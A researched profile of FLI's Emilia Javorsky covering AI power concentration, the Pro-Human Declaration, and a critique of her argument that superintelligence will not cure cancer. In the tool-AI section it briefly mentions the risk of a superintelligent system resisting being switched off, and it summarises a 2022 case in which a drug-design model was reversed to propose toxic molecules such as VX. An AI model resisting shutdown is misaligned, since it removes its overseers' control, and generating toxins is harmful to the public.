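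Her model was the American drug regulator, the FDA. Before it set standards, she said, sellers of snake oil and toxic products flourished because buyers couldn't tell what was safe. In her account, shared standards forced companies to compete on safety. The history is broadly right, although she credited the change to the FDA's Modernization Act, which dates from 1997. Congress began requiring proof of safety before sale in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people.

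People who think regulation concentrates power can also point to the FDA. Winning approval for a new drug commonly costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and small firms often sell promising compounds to large ones that can afford the final trials. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that strict licensing of AI models would also concentrate power. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at the Carnegie Council, worried that giving corporations total control over large models would surrender "unbelievable power to the leading AI oligopoly". But he also took the risks of open models seriously and found the choice hard.

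A pause should narrow the gap between companies, because a limit on training above a certain level stops the leaders there while others catch up. A licence probably widens the gap, because it makes it harder for new companies to enter the market. But either one has to be enforced, and governments would hold the power to inspect every large data centre.

Javorsky's proposals are weakest here. She suggested that a national AI effort might resemble the Manhattan Project, but that project was so secret that Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president. A government may also side with the companies. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, quotes Aguirre as saying that the US government was the only body able to control the companies and is now "backing" them.

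Javorsky might answer that delay is worse. She said in 2024 that people would never again have as much collective power as they did then, because it would shrink as the systems improved. She also doubted that the winners would share. Her example was Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, who is as good a hobbit as anyone could find but still can't throw the ring into the fire.

For that reason she wanted binding promises in advance. One of her colleagues was working on the "windfall clause", under which a company whose profits reached a set share of the world economy would have to distribute some of them. She admitted that nobody had settled who would pay out the money or how they would find everyone entitled to it. She said a few companies had committed to the idea, but did not name them. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was probably the closest example, and the company's decision to drop it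 when it restructured in 2025 somewhat supports her point about Frodo.

Her program responded in the summer of 2024 with a call for grant proposals, making up to $4 million available for projects to reduce AI-driven power concentration. Javorsky wanted applications from economists, artists and campaigners as well as engineers, mainly at nonprofits and from any country. One idea she liked was an AI assistant with a legal duty to its user, which could negotiate or read terms and conditions on that person's behalf. She also wanted tools that help people cooperate or agree on facts. Applicants had to take safety seriously, including how easily users can remove a model's guardrails.

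She took the approach from XPRIZE, which announces a prize for solving a problem and waits for entrants. $4 million is a tiny fraction of what she said it cost to train one leading model. It could pay for prototypes, but she acknowledged that decentralized projects usually fail at the next stage because they have no marketing department to help them grow.

This sort of reasoning about institutions can show what an incentive encourages. For example, a company that doesn't pay for accidents will take more risks than one that does. But the reasoning can't show how strong the incentive is, or whether a regulator will resist the companies it regulates. She would need evidence from particular laws for that, and her FDA example is the only one she worked through.

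### Imagining 2045

Javorsky calls herself "deeply techno-optimistic" and said her academic research was on making people more resistant to radiation so that they can one day live in space. She complained that dystopias are easy to write because the author only has to break something that works. She admires the paintings of space colonies that NASA's Ames center commissioned in the 1970s. She associates them with the hopeful 1960s, but their origin in a gloomier decade for America helps her claim that people can imagine good futures in bad times.

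Her program turned this into an exercise and then a course. Participants imagine that it is 2045, AI has gone well and certain problems have been solved, and they have to explain how this happened. FLI had run a similar contest in 2022, with $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to describe a 2045 in which artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years without a catastrophe, and give a timeline of the events leading up to it. Javorsky said that even when people thought some steps were unlikely, they ended up with a viable path, which gave them hope.

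The exercise can't show that a good future is possible, because the instructions stipulate success. It also can't show that one is likely. A timeline with ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance of happening, has about one chance in a thousand of coming true in full, and adding detail makes a story less probable even though it makes it more convincing. The exercise can still be useful, because someone who has to write down how the world shared the profits from AI will soon notice that no institution exists to do it, and may decide to work on one.

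Her other method starts from problems. She said people are terrible at specifying what they want but know what they would like to fix, and she mentioned education, age-related disease and clean energy. For the Foresight Institute, she discussed a good future in terms of people's innate talents, along with bioengineering and human empathy. She offers no blueprint, because "one person's utopia is another person's dystopia". She wants a future in which people can still choose among different ways to live.

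### The Pro-Human Declaration and Assembly

FLI began 2026 by trying to build a coalition. About 90 political, religious and labour figures met at a hotel in New Orleans, many without knowing who else was coming. Nguyen puts the meeting in early January, but the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) gives the dates as 26 to 28 January. In March FLI published the resulting declaration, which AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes as 34 principles under five themes. One theme is avoiding the concentration of power.

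Javorsky attended the meeting and either helped plan it or knew how FLI had planned it. FLI invited nobody from the AI industry, which she called "a very deliberate design choice". She had seen corporate interests take over other conferences "just by nature of their size and weight and funding capabilities".

There is no sign that Javorsky wrote the declaration. Tegmark invited the participants who spoke to Nguyen, and AFP says he helped coordinate the project. The Future of Life Institute wrote the preamble, according to *Keep The Future Human* (2026), an institute document from the meeting. Randi Weingarten, who leads a large teachers' union, helped with the drafting. The institute's website lists the declaration under communications, not under Javorsky's program.

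By late 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organizations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The signers include Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser under Obama. Mustafa Suleyman, a senior AI executive at Microsoft, also signed, although the industry had been excluded from the discussions.

Even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of those at the meeting, but FLI had chosen the guests. Javorsky told Nguyen that "you have to actually validate those with real people," and she thought a poll had done so. Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) describes a survey of 1,004 likely voters, who chose between pairs of opposing statements. Nguyen reports 80% support for keeping humans in charge and protecting families, and 69%, the lowest figure, for preventing monopolies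 and concentrated control, which is Javorsky's own cause.

The poll is decent evidence that the declaration's general aims are popular in both parties. It doesn't show much about support for any particular law, because respondents didn't have to weigh the aims against higher prices, slower medical research or a Chinese lead.

Those disagreements were evident at the Pro-Human Assembly, which FLI held in Washington on 15 September. Several hundred people came, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), and Senator Elizabeth Warren supported a pause on advanced AI the next day. Sanders and Bannon both demanded tougher rules. According to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026), Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from all American chips and technology. FLI lists the event under both communications and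 Futures, so Javorsky's program was involved, but her own role is unclear.

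## Superintelligence, tool AI and the promise to cure cancer

People who oppose slowing down AI often say that delay would lead to more deaths. Their usual example is cancer, which kills more than 600,000 Americans a year. Javorsky answered them in March 2026 with her essay *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, which she wrote partly because her father died of oesophageal cancer while she was a medical student.

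### What the promise assumes

Javorsky argues that AI companies use the promise of curing cancer to justify both the risks of superintelligence and the money they spend on it. That justification depends on a lack of intelligence being what holds up new treatments, and she thinks it isn't. Researchers lack good data, biology is too complicated to work out from rules, trials take years, and companies often can't make money from drugs that work. People with cancer would be waiting for a smarter machine that would run into the same obstacles.

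She also objects to the word "cure". In IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she said that different mutations drive the disease in each patient, and even in different cells of one tumour. She hopes for personalized treatments that make cancer a chronic condition people can live with. Others would count earlier diagnosis as a kind of cure, and by that measure AI could "cure" a lot of cancer without any new drugs. The Argument notes that nearly everyone with localized breast cancer survives five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread.

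Her short summary of the essay lists earlier promises that came to little, such as IBM's Watson. Three years after IBM began selling Watson to recommend cancer treatments, it was falling well short of expectations, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Watson's record is a good reason to distrust sales claims but a weak reason to doubt superintelligence, because Watson was far less capable than today's models, let alone future ones.

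### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

Javorsky argues that AI excels where the rules are complete or the data are rich. Chess has complete rules, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn immediately who won. Mathematics is similar because a computer can check every step of a proof. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), a podcast interview with Tristan Harris, she conceded that AI could massively accelerate mathematics and physics. Harris cited problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open and AI had recently solved. Such results are consistent with her concession and don't count against what she says about medicine.

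Biology has no such rulebook, so she thinks AI has to learn biology from measurements, as AlphaFold did with proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and a drug usually works by fitting into a protein. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take years, but scientists had spent decades putting their results into a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. It held about 140,000 structures in 2018, according to Couteiral's *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*. Google DeepMind used these structures to train AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and could check the predictions against shapes measured in laboratories. "As much as it is an AI story, it is a data story," Javorsky told Harris.

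Later developments mostly support her. Couteiral reports that AlphaFold's successors have brought only marginal gains despite vastly more investment, while the archive has grown to roughly 240,000 structures. Researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute found that AlphaFold2 and a similar program gave implausible structures for variant sequences because they relied more on statistical patterns than on the physics of folding (RPI, 2026). That could matter in cancer, where many of the proteins of interest are mutated.

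AlphaFold has also changed what scientists study. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins for which AlphaFold's predictions were more and less useful. Where the predictions fully covered a protein, researchers deposited 41% more experimental structures, but the extra work went disproportionately to proteins close to existing knowledge. Javorsky wants AI to encourage disruptive science, but AlphaFold, her best example, seems to have made researchers in this field somewhat more cautious.

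Cancer has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. Javorsky said the United States doesn't even have a national collection of cancer genetics and scans in compatible formats. Some of the missing data would be very hard to get. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that a biopsy captures a tumour at one moment and that measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so nobody can watch the same cells evolve.

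She also makes a weaker argument about computing power. According to her summary, simulating one human body for a week would take the age of the universe, even with the Earth covered in AI chips. But a useful model doesn't have to follow every atom. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds.

### Mice, long trials and unprofitable drugs

Javorsky told Harris that researchers can cure cancer in mice, but more than 90% of those treatments do nothing useful in people. "It is probably the best time in human history to be a mouse," she said. Her summary puts the failure rate at 97%. At either rate, better predictions about mice would not help patients much.

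Trials of the drugs that remain are slow because cancer progresses slowly. A COVID vaccine trial could produce results quickly because people develop symptoms within days of infection. Researchers may have to follow cancer patients for five or six years. Scientists had also worked on mRNA technology for more than a decade before the pandemic. Even if AI could design the next cancer drug in an afternoon, doctors would still have to wait to learn whether it kept people alive.

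Her example of bad incentives is antibiotics. Doctors hold new ones in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant, and patients take them only briefly, so sales are small. She cites halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and validated in 2020. Patients still can't get it, "not because the science failed", she writes, but because antibiotics don't pay. That explanation is too confident, because the 2020 results came from laboratory tests and mice, which she regards as poor evidence about people. A better example would have been Achaogen, which won American approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt the next year.

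Antibiotics are a poor comparison for cancer drugs, because cancer drugs are the pharmaceutical industry's biggest market. Some cancer drugs still fail for financial reasons. Marcus, in *F Cancer*, repeats her example of tanespimycin, which was hard to manufacture and had little time left on its patent. But a company with a drug that reliably cured a common cancer would have no trouble finding buyers. Gilead's cure for hepatitis C earned tens of billions of dollars before sales fell because fewer patients were left to treat.

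### Checking her numbers

Javorsky compares the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that she says private markets will spend building superintelligence in 2026. Her arithmetic is right, since the first is 1.3% of the second, but she is comparing one government agency's budget with a whole industry's spending, much of it on data centres that also run chatbots, advertising and ordinary cloud services. She also leaves out drug companies, which spend more than $200 billion a year on research worldwide, with cancer their largest field. A fairer comparison would probably still show more money going into AI than into cancer research, but far less than 75 times as much.

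It also isn't clear that money spent on data centres could go to the institute instead. Congress sets the institute's budget, which wouldn't rise automatically if Microsoft built fewer data centres. Her claim that AI is drawing venture capital away from biotech is more plausible because investors can choose between the two. But higher interest rates have also hurt biotech, so AI is not the only possible cause.

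Her figures for oesophageal cancer are about right. She remembers a five-year survival rate of 20% from the time of her father's illness and found 21.9% when she looked again 14 years later. The rate in American statistics from around 2011 was slightly below 20%, so the real gain may be a few points, which is still miserably slow progress. But the rate was about 5% in the 1970s, and five-year survival figures describe people who fell ill years ago, so they reflect little of the effect of the newest treatments.

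She also chose one of the deadlier cancers. Across all cancers, five-year survival in the United States has risen from about half in the mid-1970s to about 70%, and the age-adjusted death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991. *The Roadmap Forward*, which she published with the essay, wrongly claims that mortality rates "have barely budged" since the 1970s. Her claim that drug approvals have been flat for decades is also wrong, since American regulators approved roughly twice as many new drugs a year in the past decade as in the 2000s. These figures undermine her argument that knowledge has exploded while patients have gained almost nothing, though they don't prove that more intelligence would cure cancer, because less smoking explains much of the fall in deaths.

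The explosion in medical knowledge is doubtful. Javorsky writes that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and, by some estimates, every 73 days by 2020. The Center for Humane Technology printed a correction under its interview, tracing the claim to a 2011 paper that gives no method for reaching it. Because the paper is from 2011, its figure for 2020 could only have been a forecast. Doubling every 73 days would also mean a 32-fold increase each year, which is hard to believe of anything except perhaps the amount of stored data. Even a large increase in papers wouldn't mean that more people or machines could make sense of them.

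The center corrected a second claim, that medicine has yet to cure any complex chronic disease. Doctors can cure hepatitis C and have effectively cured some types of leukaemia. The leukaemias matter more here because they are cancers. Harris, a friend of Javorsky's, challenged her very little on air, so the center deserves credit for checking her claims afterwards.

### Amodei's answer

Javorsky's essay mainly targets Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoting his prediction that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. But *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essay in which Amodei made the prediction, discusses most of the obstacles she raises. He lists slow experiments, missing data, the complexity of living things, and human constraints such as the rules for clinical trials. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and that a cancer cure may need some minimum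 time however clever the researchers are.

He disagrees with her about what AI would do. He means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people or robots to carry them out, and invents new ways to measure things, rather than a program that only analyses the data people give it. If cancer research is short of data, a machine that is better at collecting it would help. He thinks that major discoveries, such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that with many more talented researchers, they could come ten times as often. As evidence, he notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and that some come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

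This is a serious reply, and an awkward one for Javorsky because she also thinks better measurement should come first. But she told Harris that there are already more scientists than laboratories can support. If so, a million virtual biologists would compete for the same benches and tissue samples. Robots might eventually relieve the shortage, but Jacob Kimmel, who runs a longevity company, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research. Amodei is probably right that ingenuity limits the discovery of new methods, and Javorsky is probably right that ingenuity matters much less once a treatment has to be tested on people.

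By 2026 Amodei and Javorsky agreed on much about that later stage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, and that without reform AI would "simply jam or overload this system". He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some tests, and to use early biological signs that a drug is working. Javorsky also wants to use these early signs, but researchers have to validate them against what eventually happens to patients, which takes years of ordinary trials.

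Amodei's public promises are harder to defend than his essays. In mid-2026 he tweeted that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people thought it deceptive. He added that the remedy was to actually cure it. In November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market flotation, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in probably less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Germany's former health minister, Karl Lauterbach, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years.

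Amodei's own figures make meeting the deadline look very unlikely. A drug that entered the regulatory process now would reach patients in about 2034. Unless approval becomes much faster, that leaves about two years to find all the other drugs needed. Amodei was also selling shares, and Javorsky complains about the promise being used for that purpose.

### Marcus's partial disagreement

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, agrees with Javorsky that no algorithm will magically solve cancer and that incentives stop some useful drugs from reaching patients. But he thinks she "downplays just how important getting the right algorithm is". He wants deeper forms of AI that can reason about chemistry, physics and biology, and doesn't think current systems are close.

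If Marcus is right, intelligence is one of the bottlenecks after all. That wouldn't vindicate the companies, because he doubts they are building the right kind. Javorsky could accept much of this. In her essay, she asks whether intelligence is what's missing for each problem, and she says current AI already fills some gaps in drug development. But if today's tools are as limited as Marcus thinks, her plan to scale them up will achieve less than she hopes.

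### Her three-part roadmap

*The Roadmap Forward* first proposes funding AI tools that already help with specific tasks, such as finding drug targets, predicting toxicity, reading scans and running trials. Javorsky names well over a hundred organizations doing this work and contrasts these "true builders" with Big Tech. The contrast is less clear than she suggests, because her list includes Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and Nvidia.

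The second part is about cancer itself, and much of it has little to do with AI. She wants less smoking, more screening and vaccination, and a national data commons linking patients' genes, scans, treatments and outcomes. She also wants to cut the cost of CAR-T therapy, which reprograms immune cells to attack cancer, from about $500,000 to between $10,000 and $20,000.

The third part lists ten blockers to medical progress. Javorsky's highest priority among the technical ones is finding measurements that show early whether a treatment is working, which could shorten trials from decades to years. Her other priorities include recording what healthy bodies look like over time. She admires UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people and lets researchers look for signs of disease long before symptoms appear. She also wants regulators to grant conditional approval sooner, then withdraw drugs quickly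 if later trials fail.

Most of these ideas are sensible, and many have been around for years. The roadmap has no budget and no overall order of priorities, so it can't show that a billion dollars spent this way would save more lives than a billion spent on AI models. Javorsky calls it "deliberately incomplete" and admits that much of it may be wrong.

Recent results in oncology modestly support her case for tool AI. Moderna's personalized cancer vaccine involved machine learning, and adding it to an existing drug roughly halved the risk of recurrence or death in a mid-stage melanoma trial. But Transformer rejects the claim that AI discovered the vaccine, because human trials began before ChatGPT existed. As of mid-2026, no drug that its makers describe as AI-discovered had reached the market, and neither side could point to a cancer that AI had cured.

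### Whether tools avoid the risks

Javorsky told Harris that superintelligence carries systemic risks, while AI tools combined with institutional reform do not. With the tools, she said, you can "have your cake and eat it too". She is probably right about the danger she and FLI worry about most, losing control of a system more capable than people, because a program that reads mammograms won't resist being switched off.

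It isn't true of misuse. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had reversed a drug-design model so that it favored toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Toxicity prediction is one of the tools Javorsky recommends. Someone would still have to make the chemical, which is a considerable safeguard, but narrow tools for designing viruses or proteins could pose larger dangers. Her own roadmap also warns that AI can worsen bad incentives in healthcare, citing note-taking software that led to inflated bills.

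The line between tools and general systems is another problem. Javorsky said that specialized models, "not ChatGPT", were unlocking progress in medicine. But general models have done much of the recent work in mathematics, and they also suit some jobs on her roadmap. Constantin reports that Anthropic's founders say their work can cut the time to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". A drug company may well get more from one general model than from ten separate tools.

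Her case doesn't depend on such a sharp distinction. She could argue that existing AI, general or specialized, offers enough medical benefit that developing superintelligence isn't worth the danger. Medical data can't show whether she would be right, because nobody has seen what superintelligence would add. The answer also depends on how much risk people will accept for an earlier cure. Emma Pierson, a Berkeley AI professor whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. She has written that she would wait a little longer for a cure if that let the world approach advanced AI more carefully.
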